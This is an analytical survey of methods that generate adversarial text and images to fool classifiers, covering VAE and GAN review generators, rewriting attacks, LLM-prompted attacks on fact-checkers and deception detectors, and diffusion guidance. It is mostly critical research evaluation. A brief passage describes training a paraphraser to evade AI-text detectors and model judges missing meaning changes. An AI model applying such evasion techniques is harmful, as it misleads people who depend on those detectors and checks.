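### Training a decoder to write misclassified reviews

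In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a decoder to write film reviews that f misclassifies, without starting from existing ones. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common kind of recurrent network. A class embedding determines whether the decoder writes a favourable or an unfavourable review. They used KL annealing and word dropout to stop the decoder from ignoring z.

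The attacked classifier was TextCNN, which applies convolutions to the word vectors of a text. Ren and colleagues had white-box access to it and kept its weights fixed. With x′ for the generated review and t for the wrong class, the attack loss is

L_adv = −E[log f(t | x′)].

The gradient reaches the decoder through the Gumbel-softmax blend. (The published formula takes the logarithm of the score and the noise together, which is undefined whenever their sum is negative. Jang and colleagues add the noise to the logarithm of the probability, and this is presumably what Ren and colleagues did too.)

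The attack loss has the same loophole as in image generation, since a review that really belongs to the wrong class also lowers it. Ren and colleagues therefore added a separate discriminator for each class. The discriminator Dₖ learns to tell real reviews of class k from generated reviews that are supposed to belong to class k, by maximising

Lₖ = E[log Dₖ(x)] + E[log(1 − Dₖ(x′))],

where Dₖ(x) is the probability it gives to x being real. A well-written complaint would pass as a real review, but the discriminator for favourable reviews compares it only with praise and can learn to reject it. The discriminators also receive blends of word vectors, so that the decoder can learn from them. The generator minimises the joint loss

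L_joint = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σₖ Lₖ.

The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss, and φ sets the strength of the attack. Training starts with a normal autoencoder, then alternates between updating the discriminators and the generator. Dunn and colleagues similarly started with a normal GAN. Training took about one hour for the smaller dataset and three for the larger. Afterwards, the attacker draws a random z and chooses a class, and the decoder generates a sentence from them.

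The discriminators still influence the decoder when φ is 7, partly because the attack term becomes small once a review fools f. If f gives the wrong class a probability of 1%, the attack term adds about 32 to the loss and outweighs all the other terms. At 90%, it adds only 0.7. When a review's discriminator raises its estimate that the review is real from 10% to 90%, the loss falls by 2.2, so once a review fools f, the decoder can lower the loss more by making the review resemble real ones of the requested class. Dunn and colleagues deliberately built a similar levelling-off into their image attack.

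### What the discriminators contribute

Ren and colleagues used two sets of film reviews: RT, which has 10,662 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and IMDB, which has 50,000 longer ones. For each value of φ, they generated 50,000 reviews and counted how many f misclassified. They also judged by hand whether each of 100 generated reviews was valid. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last row comes from a decoder trained without discriminators.

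| Training | RT, fooled f | RT, valid | IMDB, fooled f | IMDB, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 (no attack) | 10.3 | 31 | 20.1 | 21 |
| φ = 1 | 24.5 | 74 | 30.7 | 73 |
| φ = 3 | 69.4 | 76 | 74.5 | 75 |
| φ = 7 | 90.2 | 75 | 93.9 | 73 |
| No discriminators | 94.1 | 15 | 94.3 | 12 |

Removing the discriminators slightly improved the attack success rate but greatly reduced validity. On RT, 94.1% of the reviews fooled f but only 15% were valid, compared with 90.2% and 75% with the discriminators. Choosing a generator by attack success rate alone would therefore have favored the worse one. Each validity figure comes from a sample of 100 and has a margin of error of up to ten points either way, so the small differences between φ = 1 and φ = 7 could be due to chance, but the drop in validity without the discriminators is far too large for that.

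Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the loophole. Without discriminators, they argue, the decoder puts words such as "bad" into reviews that are meant to be favourable. This is plausible, but the reviews also became much less fluent, so some may have been invalid because they were incomprehensible. The single validity figure does not distinguish complaints that f classified correctly from gibberish that has no label.

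Ren and colleagues count a review as valid only if it fools f, so multiplying 75% by 90.2% would count that condition twice. But their figures for weak attacks don't fit this definition. At φ = 1 on RT, only 24.5% of reviews fooled f, yet the paper reports 74% as valid, which is impossible if the 100 reviews were a random sample of all the output. Perhaps Ren and colleagues sampled only reviews that had fooled f, or checked only the class.

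The choice between these readings matters less for strong attacks. At φ = 7, between about 65% and 75% of all RT reviews both fooled f and had the requested class, whichever reading is used. At φ = 1, the share can't exceed 24.5%. A stronger attack therefore yields more usable reviews, even though the validity column is flat.

### Fluency, variety and the reviews themselves

Ren and colleagues measured fluency with a language model trained on real reviews. They report a "perplexity" of 2.79 for RT reviews at φ = 7, but the printed formula gives the average negative log-probability per word. Perplexity is the exponential of that number, or about 16, assuming natural logarithms. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely words. Between φ = 0 and φ = 7, the printed figure rises by a sixth, from 2.40 to 2.79, while the perplexity rises by almost half,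 from 11 to 16. Without discriminators, the printed figure is 7.32, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,500.

A review with low perplexity can still be poorly written, because language models also assign high probability to repetitive text. One IMDB review, requested as favourable, begins "a lot of fun to watch", describes its hero going to the Himalayas and then repeats "in a limb" several times. A reader could guess the requested class from the opening, but would be unlikely to believe that a person wrote the rest. Another review, requested as unfavourable, is "thoroughly impressed" by a film that "was so bad", so people could reasonably disagree about its label.

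The best and shortest published example is "theres no reason to be disappointed". It is clearly favourable, but f classified it as unfavourable with 99% confidence, probably because "no" and "disappointed" are common in complaints. The error shows that f did not handle the negation.

The reviews were fairly varied. Across a million of them, on average, less than 18% of a review's four-word sequences also occurred in the training data. Ren and colleagues counted more than 70% of the reviews as unique, but their standard was lenient. A review qualified if no other single review contained more than about 80% of its four-word sequences, so up to 30% of the reviews were near-copies.

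TextCNN was a fairly easy target, since it classified only 70.6% of ordinary RT reviews and 81.7% of IMDB reviews correctly. Ren and colleagues did not test whether their generated reviews fooled any other classifier. They also used the generator to rewrite existing reviews, and added its output to TextCNN's training data as a defence.

### Asking a large language model instead

Large language models now write far more fluently than a small GRU trained on a few thousand reviews. They also allow a simpler attack, in which the attacker describes the requested class in a prompt, generates many texts and keeps those that f misclassifies. This requires no latent vector or gradient, only the labels that f outputs. But nothing steers the model towards texts that f misclassifies, so the more accurate f is, the more texts the attacker has to discard.

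Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, use this approach on textual entailment to find new training data. For each premise and requested label, they look up similar labelled examples, two for each of the three labels, and put them in the prompt. The language model Llama 4 Scout then writes a new hypothesis. They discard it if the attacked classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, gives the requested label. Three other language models (Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3) label the remaining pairs, and they keep a pair only if all three give the requested label. They tested two ways of looking up examples, with roughly 30,000 candidates each, and 6,637 and 5,991 candidates passed both filters, or about one in five. An earlier version of the system, *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), used the same three models to check labels, and neither version relies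 on people to check them.

The filter matters because, as with images, f's apparent errors include the generator's mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new hypotheses have the wrong relation to their premise, and that f is right 88% of the time, about RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI. It will misclassify about 108 of the 900 good hypotheses and disagree with the requested label on at least 88 of the 100 bad ones. Before any label check, nearly half of the apparent adversarial examples have the wrong label, even though only 10% of all the new hypotheses do.

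A language model that agrees with people more often will be better at removing mislabelled pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, compared several models with human labels on 1,350 entailment pairs. The best, Gemini Flash, agreed with the human labels 81.6% of the time. In the example above, a single judge with that accuracy on good and bad pairs alike would let through about 16 bad pairs and 88 good ones, so roughly 15% of the final set would be mislabelled. Requiring three such judges to accept each pair would reduce this to about 1% if their mistakes were independent, but would also reject nearly half of the good pairs. Language models probably misjudge many of the same sentences, so the benefit of requiring unanimity is smaller. The three judges that Kazoom and colleagues used may also be better or worse than Gemini Flash at this task.

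Other recent projects check labels differently. *ToxiGAN* (2026) uses a language model to help generate toxic text, in order to enlarge the training sets of hate speech classifiers rather than to attack the classifiers. One of its measures is the average score an automatic toxicity rater gives a group of texts. This average can look right even if many of the texts are harmless, and it is a poor check on finer labels, such as racism and sexism in one of the datasets.

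Nobody has to check the labels of adversarial texts written to test detectors of AI-written text, because the label records where a text came from, and no choice of words can change that. *DACTYL* (2025) tests such detectors on texts from a small Llama model that its developers had trained further. A detector is wrong whenever it attributes one of these texts to a person.

Hate speech is different, because a language model may respond to a request for a hateful text with a harmless one. *HateBench* (2025) had people label all 11,016 texts it collected from six language models. Two people first labelled each text, and a majority vote decided the final label. These labels are much stronger evidence of a text's class than the prompt or an automatic score, but the texts were a general test of hate speech detectors and were not selected for fooling one. The labels therefore don't show how often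 texts belong to their requested class when an attacker keeps only those that a detector appears to misclassify.

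## Rewriting a given sentence while keeping its label

In conditional rewriting, an attacker takes a sentence x with true label y and has a generator G reword it as x′ = G(x). The attack works if the target classifier f is wrong about the new sentence, f(x′) ≠ y, while people still give it the label y. The label of x is a better guide to the label of x′ than a request for a favourable review, but the rewriting can still change the label.

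Take the favourable review "I was sorry when this film ended", and suppose that f classifies it correctly. Here are three rewrites that f classifies as unfavourable:

- "I didn't want this film to end" is still favourable, so f is wrong and the attack has worked.
- "I couldn't wait for this film to end" is a complaint, so f is right.
- "I didn't expect this film to end there" could praise a bold ending or complain about an abrupt one, so it has no clear label.

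Only the first of the three rewrites is an adversarial example. Counting shared words would not distinguish it from the other two, because all three have most of their words in common.

Many older attacks on text replace single words by a fixed rule. TextFooler, for example, swaps words for near neighbours in a space of word vectors until f's prediction changes. The rule takes little account of the rest of the sentence. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows TextFooler turning "The two men are friends" into "The three men are dudes", and a day off into a "nowadays off". A model trained to rewrite sentences can reorder them and choose words that fit together, but its training must include something that preserves the label.

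### Aiming just past the classifier's border

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, started with an autoencoder that could reproduce Yelp reviews almost perfectly. They then trained it to make small changes that fool a fixed sentiment classifier, using Gumbel-softmax blends to pass the gradient through the choice of words. Training minimises

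λ₁ · (λ₂ · L_copy + (1 − λ₂) · L_sem) + (1 − λ₁) · log f(y | x′).

L_copy is low when the decoder reproduces x, L_sem compares the average word vectors of x and x′, and the last term falls as f gives the true label a lower probability. (The published L_sem is the similarity itself, so minimising it would reward a change of meaning. Presumably it should have a minus sign.)

These terms leave the familiar loophole open, because replacing "great" with "awful" alters one word and barely moves the average. Xu and colleagues therefore added two protections. One is a softened target. Instead of pushing f towards 100% for the wrong class, they aim for 60% wrong and 40% right. If p is the probability of the wrong class, the attack loss becomes

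−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At p = 0.99 it is 1.85, which is worse than the 1.42 for a review that f still gets right with 90% confidence. The rewriter therefore gains nothing by filling a favourable review with complaints. The drawback is that sentences near f's border may be unclear to people as well.

The other protection is counter-fitted word vectors. In ordinary vectors, opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" lie close together, so a decoder can easily swap them. Counter-fitting uses resources such as a thesaurus to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Xu and colleagues also added a copy mask to keep the sentence intact. It lets the decoder rewrite only the words with the most weight in a sentiment classifier and copies all the others.

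Two annotators judged a small sample of rewrites from each version. These are the percentages in each category:

| Version | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Unable to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label protection | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Softened targets | 46 | 10 | 44 |
| Softened targets, counter-fitted vectors | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| The same with copying | 68 | 2 | 30 |

The unprotected rewriter mostly produced text that nobody could label, and it seldom reversed the sentiment. Softened targets were meant to reduce these reversals but did not. They seem to have helped by preserving more of each review, since overlap with the original rose from 66 to 80 on a 100-point scale. However, only the unprotected version had a term to balance attacks on favourable and unfavourable reviews, so softened targets may not account for the whole difference. Copying added little agreement with the original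 sentiment but raised the overlap by another six points.

Xu and colleagues then had crowd workers label 50 successful rewrites for each of three methods at each of two attack strengths. Their rewriter kept the original sentiment more often than TextFooler and HotFlip, another word-substitution attack, though workers found TextFooler's sentences more natural. They deliberately kept all the attacks weak so that the text would stay readable. At the two strengths, the classifier still got 77.1% and 66.5% of the reviews right, down from 96.8%. The rewriter's good label preservation was therefore measured at strengths where the attack changes the classifier's answer on between a fifth and a third of reviews.

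One published rewrite shows why copying helps. In the original, a reviewer calls a company "hard to deal with" and tells readers to "avoid" it when looking for a home. The rewriter changed "avoid" to "canceling", which is ungrammatical, but the complaint is still clear because the rest of the review stayed the same. The rewrites rarely fooled a separate BERT classifier. At the weaker setting, it classified 92.6% of them correctly, compared with 97.0% of ordinary reviews. This is not surprising, because the rewrites were designed to land only just across one classifier's decision boundary.

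### Changing the product but not the opinion

CAT-Gen preserves a review's label by changing only an attribute chosen in advance, the product category. For example, it may turn a film review into a clothing review. The method assumes that the category does not affect whether the review is favourable.

Training has three stages. First, an encoder and a decoder learn to copy Amazon reviews, with the category as an extra input. This stage does the most to keep the rewritten reviews fluent. The decoder then learns to rewrite each review for a new category, guided by a classifier that recognises categories. In the final stage, the program tries all nine other categories for each review and keeps the version on which the sentiment classifier does worst. This assumes that the original sentiment label still applies.

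Keeping the label depends on category and sentiment being independent, which the data support only partly. Wang and colleagues trained the category classifier on equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. This makes category and sentiment independent across the dataset but not within a sentence, because the same words can be praise for one product and criticism of another.

The premise fails in one of the paper's examples. In a favourable review, a mystery is "not as predictable as some", which is praise. In the clothing version, the garment is "not as predictable as pictured", which sounds like a complaint that it doesn't match its photograph. The new review also mentions "good fabric", so most people would probably still call it favourable, and f's answer of "unfavourable" would then be wrong. If the sentence about predictability had been the whole review, changing the category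 to clothing would have reversed its label.

The decoder can also change the opinion for reasons unrelated to the category. When it turned a book review into a kitchen review, "lacking in good directions" became "covered in good directions". The opening complaint remained, but the label became less clear.

Wang and colleagues did not ask people to label the rewrites, and they did not test the model with individual parts removed. The closest they came to an ablation was varying how many categories the program could try. More categories lowered f's accuracy further, but each new category also gave the sentiment another chance to change. In the transfer test, a classifier with a different architecture was 51.5% accurate on CAT-Gen's successful rewrites, compared with 85.6% on TextFooler's. This may mean that CAT-Gen finds more general errors, but some of the apparent transfer may come from rewrites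 that reversed the opinion and that both classifiers labeled correctly.

The evidence on fluency is mixed too. CAT-Gen's text was the most predictable under two of the three language models used to measure fluency, but TextFooler's was slightly more predictable under the third. One rewrite begins "i will play this pan for hours at a time", which is grammatical but makes little sense in a review of a pan.

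### Rewarding paraphrases and misspellings

Misspellings offer a simpler way to keep a label. People read "gud" as "good", but a classifier that works with whole words may not have it in its vocabulary. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) presents a rewriter that can both replace and misspell words. A word-level decoder chooses each word, and a character-level decoder spells it out, with or without an error. The decoders also receive a "perturbation vector" that indicates which words most affect f's output, so that they can concentrate the changes there.

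The rewriter first trained on 5 million pairs of texts, mostly paraphrases, with random typing errors in up to a tenth of the words. Reinforcement learning then taught it to fool f, using only f's output probabilities. At each step, the program compares a randomly sampled rewrite with the one the model gets by always choosing the most probable option. If the sampled rewrite earns a higher reward, training makes it more likely. The reward is

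(1 − f(y | x′)) + 0.5 · S + 0.25 · E,

where S measures similarity in meaning and E similarity in spelling, each estimated by a separate network.

These weights protect the label only weakly. If S runs from 0 to 1, losing all similarity in meaning lowers the reward by 0.5, while lowering f's probability for the true label from 0.9 to 0.1 raises it by 0.8. Replacing "good" with "bad" would also reduce the spelling similarity only slightly. The early training on paraphrases probably does more to preserve the label and fluency. Vijayaraghavan and Roy credit it with limiting the drift in meaning when they set the two similarity weights close to zero.

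On IMDB film reviews, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%, a relative drop of 79.4%. The drop was 73.5% with a decoder that worked only with characters and 71.5% without the perturbation vector. Removing reinforcement learning roughly halved the drop, to 38.1%. Nobody labelled the output of these reduced versions, so the ablation can't show which part preserves the label.

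Three workers each labeled the sentiment of 100 successful rewrites from the full model, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original. This is high for such a strong attack, but two features of the test probably raised it. The workers also saw the original text, which could have influenced their answers, and a long review contains many clues to its sentiment, so changing a few words seldom reverses it. The workers rated similarity to the original at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the changes were noticeable. Vijayaraghavan and Roy did not have them rate fluency.

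### Handing the rewriting to a large language model

Large language models can paraphrase fluently without special training. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) prompts small open models to rephrase each part of a text. Its system, TREPAT, splits the rephrasings into small edits, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and searches for a combination that changes f's prediction.

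On a fact-checking task with at most 50 queries per text, these edits fooled a BERT classifier 44% of the time. Using the rephrasings whole raised this to 64% but lowered an automatic score for similarity in meaning from 0.82 to 0.73. Two linguists compared TREPAT's edits with word substitutions without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT as closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison did not measure how many of TREPAT's texts kept their label.

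Later attacks give the language model more control. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses several prompted models to explain f's answer, plan a change, write the new text and score its similarity to the original. If the attack fails, they try again, for up to eight rounds. With GPT-4o in every role, including the attacked classifier, the success rate ranged from 47% on one set of spam messages to 97% on hate speech. A filter for unusually high perplexity, set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, missed at least 94% of the successful GPT-4o rewrites, so the rewrites were fluent by that measure.

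However, many of the rewrites may not have kept their label. Sultana and colleagues inspected them and found that hateful and toxic messages had become less aggressive and that spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. The model that scored similarity had still accepted these rewrites. A classifier is right not to flag a message that is no longer abusive. Sultana and colleagues did not count such cases, so it is unknown how much of the 97% consists of real errors.

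Language models soften text like this even when nobody asks them to attack a classifier. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini paraphrased sentences that experts had sorted by how offensive they were, and 87.1% of formal or polite sentences stayed in the same class, compared with 37.9% of derogatory ones and 15.6% of taboo ones. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), an automatic rater scored one text about the pandemic as mostly negative before a Llama model paraphrased it and slightly positive afterwards. Such a shift could change the label of a review, though it does not change whether a news story is false.

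### How much of the success comes from rewording alone

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful of these tests, an attack on a classifier that judges whether a personal story is truthful or made up. Llama 3.3 and human volunteers each had up to ten attempts to rewrite a story so that the classifier would change its answer, and they saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. The true label depends on the text's origin, as in tests of AI-text detectors, so rewording doesn't change it as long as the story stays the same.

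To check this, 349 other people judged whether each story followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals. The human rewrites scored worse, and Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated ones. The summaries left out many details, so the raters could have missed smaller changes. The attackers had instructions to write naturally, but the raters did not score fluency.

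Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as truthful but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as invented. People achieved 52.7% and 52.2%. Llama's uneven results suggest that the classifier associates its usual style with truthfulness, and a further test supports this. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as truthful, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt with the attack prompt. Ordinary rewording therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the first attempt's success, and the instruction to deceive accounts for the rest. Few studies of rewriting attacks include this comparison, and without it one can't tell whether an attack is skilful or the classifier performs badly on any paraphrase.

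Attackers can also train a language model for the task instead of prompting it. *StealthRL* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to paraphrase AI-written text so that detectors miss it. The model gets one reward for evading detection and another for keeping the text similar to the original.

### When the rewrite corrects the claim

Fact-checking gives a clearer test of label preservation, because one can check whether the text still makes a false claim. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false claims in five ways, without feedback from the attacked classifiers. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. Mistral-7B's rewrite corrected the year to 2007, so the classifier was right to stop rejecting the claim.

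Cen and colleagues built an automatic check that breaks each claim into separate facts and tests whether the rewrite keeps all of them. The gap between fooling the classifier and doing so with the claim intact was largest for rewrites that were supposed to weaken or leave out details. In one set of 375 claims, rewrites of 294 (78.4%) fooled the classifier, but only one (0.27%) did so while keeping the false claim. This is an extreme case, because the instruction was to lose detail. But two experts also examined 400 rewrites from all five methods, including some that had not fooled a classifier, and the published figures imply that they found only about 45% valid.

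When a model judged each rewritten text as a whole, it accepted 69.5% of the rewrites, but the experts considered only 60% of those valid. When it checked them fact by fact, it accepted 52.5%, of which the experts considered 81% valid. An attack success rate based on the whole-text judgement would therefore include many rewrites that had lost the original claim.

### Hedges that a model judge lets through

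An attack can also weaken a claim instead of changing it. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite political statements to fool fact-checking systems that look up evidence. A second GPT-4o agent improved the instructions after each failure, with ten queries per statement. The attack fooled three modern systems 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Word-level and character-level attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time, but they had to be developed on a substitute classifier because the real systems returned no probabilities.

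The successful rewrites often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". These words can change the correct verdict, since a statement that something might have happened can be true even if it didn't happen. A similar change to a review would turn "I was sorry when this film ended" into "Some viewers might be sorry when this film ends", which no longer gives the writer's opinion.

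Bethany and colleagues required each rewrite to pass two similarity scores and a GPT-4o check that the main assertion was unchanged. They set the similarity thresholds using human judgements of 200 other pairs, but no person checked the rewrites that fooled the systems. A separate model checked grammar and flow. The successful rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals (73 to 111, compared with 207) but were longer and harder to read, so they were fluent but not necessarily in the style of a political statement.

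Model judges can miss this sort of change. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, such as by changing "often" to "always". Four language models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, once with the rest of the passage untouched and once after another model had reworded it. The altered sentence was identical in both versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the claim had changed, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was also reworded. For GLM 5.3 Flash, the count rose from 0 of 74 to 18 of 78. The rewording may have introduced other changes of meaning, but those should have led to more rejections.

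The judges made far fewer errors when a short checklist in the prompt told them to look for changes in certainty, frequency and scope. Three of the four models then approved at most one altered passage each, while Gemma 4 still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not include faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so the test doesn't measure how many good rewrites the checklist would reject.

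## Steering a diffusion model between the true class and a wrong one

A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so an attacker can push the image gradually towards a wrong answer. The attacker takes a pretrained model that already draws the requested class and changes only the sampling, not the weights. At each step, the modified sampling steers the unfinished image towards both the class that people should see and the class that the attacked classifier f should report. Whether the finished image keeps its true label depends on how the attacker balances the two.

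### One denoising step

Let x₀ be a clean image. Its noisy version at step t is

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε,

where ε is random noise and aₜ² + bₜ² = 1. At the start of sampling aₜ is close to 0, so xₜ is almost pure static, and by the end bₜ is close to 0. A network receives xₜ and the step number, usually with a class or a prompt, and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Removing that noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

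x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ ε̂) / aₜ.

DDIM, a common sampling method, then mixes the two estimates again with slightly less noise:

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁ x̂₀ + bₜ₋₁ ε̂.

For example, a pixel might have a noisy value of 1.0 at a step where aₜ is 0.6 and bₜ is 0.8. If the network estimates the noise at 0.5, this gives a clean value of (1.0 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1.0. If the next weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.8 · 1.0 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1. Real samplers take much smaller steps, and the older DDPM method also adds a little fresh noise at each one.

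The first x̂₀ would make a poor final image. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and x̂₀ is roughly their average, so it is blurry for the same reason as autoencoder images. It sharpens as the noise decreases.

### Guidance with and without a separate classifier

To draw a particular class y, the sampler needs the direction in which xₜ becomes more probable as a noisy picture of that class. Bayes' rule splits this direction in two:

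∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ).

A denoiser that works without labels supplies the first gradient on the right, which equals −ε̂/bₜ. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier supplies the other one, and somebody has to train that classifier on noisy images. Classifier-free guidance needs no such classifier. The denoiser learns to work both with and without a label, and the difference between its two estimates gives the same direction:

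ε̂_guided = ε̂(xₜ) + ω [ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ)].

The number ω sets the strength of the guidance. In the pixel example, suppose the noise estimate is 0.5 without the label and 0.4 with it. At ω = 1 the sampler uses 0.4, which raises the clean value from 1.0 to 1.13. At ω = 2.5 it uses 0.25, which raises the clean value to 1.33. A strength above 1 therefore exaggerates the label's effect. Collins and colleagues point out that samples are then no longer guaranteed in theory to follow the real distribution of the class, but the pictures often look better. Zhao and Schwing found that guidance also moves samples away from class borders, which hinders an attacker who wants images near f's border.

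### Adding the wrong class

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, use both kinds of guidance at once. Classifier-free guidance draws the true class y, and f itself, with white-box access, supplies the gradient for the wrong class, written ỹ here because t now counts steps. After each ordinary step, they apply the correction

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + s σₜ² ∇ log f(ỹ | xₜ₋₁),

where σₜ² is the variance of the fresh noise in that step and s the strength of the attack. They set s to 0.5 for MNIST digits and 0.7 for ImageNet. They also adjust the starting noise. Once an image is complete, they compute the gradient of log f(ỹ | x₀) at the finished picture, add a multiple of it to the noise they started from, and sample again, for ten rounds on MNIST and five on ImageNet.

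Collins and colleagues spell out the assumption behind the combined rule. It treats y and ỹ as independent given the noisy image:

p(xₜ, y, ỹ) = p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ) · p(ỹ | xₜ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y, ỹ) drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the image. What remains is

∇ log p(xₜ | y, ỹ) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ) + ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ).

AdvDiff's score weights the true-class gradient by a strength ω and the wrong-class gradient by s, with f in place of p(ỹ | xₜ).

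The assumption that y and ỹ are independent given xₜ holds when xₜ is a finished image, because f's prediction depends only on the pixels. It fails partway through sampling, when y and ỹ both depend on how the image will turn out. Suppose that xₜ is equally likely to end as a 4 or a 9, and that f classifies 98% of the finished digits correctly and labels the rest as the other digit. The probability of ending with a 4 that f classifies as a 9 is then 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.01. Assuming independence gives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, which is 25 times too high.

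The last gradient in the exact rule would be ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ, y), the direction that makes f more likely to output "9" among pictures of 4s. AdvDiff's gradient leaves out the condition on y, so it points towards whatever makes f output "9", and the most reliable way to do that is to draw a 9. This is a familiar problem with the attack loss, and only the guidance towards y prevents it.

One could also read p(ỹ | xₜ) as f's output on the noisy picture itself, which is what AdvDiff computes. Independence then holds at every step, but f's output on a noisy picture indicates little about the finished digit. Dai and colleagues found that guidance from f achieves little in the early steps, because f can't classify such noisy input. So in their method the assumption is furthest from the truth when f has the least influence. This protection is accidental, and methods that make f useful earlier lose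 it.

### How a stronger push can lose the label

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one number x describes every image, and that a generator asked for class y draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People see class y up to x = 1.5 and the wrong class beyond it. The classifier switches to the wrong class at x = 1.0, so only images between 1.0 and 1.5 are real adversarial examples.

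If the gradient of log f(ỹ | x) had a constant value k, guidance would multiply the bell curve by e^(kx), which shifts its mean to k and leaves its width unchanged. Three strengths give these results:

| Mean after guidance | Share that fools f | Share of those that keep the label | Share of all images that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 9% |
| 1.25 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 10% | 9% |

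The attack success rate rises down the table, but each success becomes less reliable. The number of usable images peaks in the middle row, where the mean lies halfway between the two borders. The strongest guidance yields no more usable images than no guidance, and they are mixed in with far more images that f has classified correctly.

Constant pressure is a worst case. If an attacker sampled without guidance and selected every image beyond 1.0, all of the selected images would fool f and 58% would keep their label. Conditioning exactly on f's wrong answer would produce the same set. A real classifier's gradient also shrinks once the classifier is confident of the wrong class, so careful guidance should give a result between the two cases.

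The same push produces a larger share of false successes against a more accurate classifier. If f switched at 1.4 instead of 1.0, only about 9% of the successes in the middle row would keep their label. Measuring such a curve on real images would require human labels at several strengths. The diffusion attacks below were tested at several strengths, but none of those tests included human labels.

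### What AdvDiff's small pushes do to an image

On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of the image and then decodes it. They compared it with a latent search on BigGAN similar to Song and colleagues' method. Lower FID and higher Inception Score are better, but neither measures whether individual images have the right labels.

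| Attack | Success rate | FID before and after attack | Inception Score before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 12.3 → 16.2 | 385.5 → 343.8 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 12.3 → 22.8 | 385.5 → 220.8 |
| Latent search on BigGAN | 96.8% | 19.3 → 25.4 | 250.3 → 129.4 |

The attack raised FID by about a third for both AdvDiff and the BigGAN search, so AdvDiff's lower final FID comes largely from its better generator. The Inception Score favours AdvDiff more clearly, but it is computed with a classifier, and Dai and colleagues note that it falls when adversarial images transfer to that classifier. Part of the GAN's drop in Inception Score may therefore reflect better transfer.

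The untargeted version pushes away from y instead of towards a chosen ỹ. It transfers better, fooling a ResNet-152 with 52.0% of its images compared with 20.5% for the targeted version, but its image scores are worse because it directly opposes classifier-free guidance, which pushes towards y. At a strength of 10, many times the usual setting, even the targeted version produced noisy textures.

Dai and colleagues also asked 20 people to pick out digits whose label had flipped, from 50 MNIST images per method. They marked 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff digits and 425 of 1,000 from the GAN search. The AdvDiff figure is good, but the GAN figure is far worse than Song and colleagues reported for the same kind of search, where people gave the intended label to at least 84% of digits. Dai and colleagues trained their own generator and classifiers, so a weaker rerun may explain some of the gap. Their participants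 were also looking for flipped labels, which is a different task from naming each digit.

Dai and colleagues argue that the diffusion digits held up so well because a diffusion model spreads many tiny changes over a large image, whereas a GAN has a short and very sensitive latent vector, so one change to it can alter the whole picture. Collins and colleagues reran AdvDiff's guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found hardly any visible difference between images made with and without it. They think the method instead mostly adds an ordinary small perturbation to a synthetic picture.

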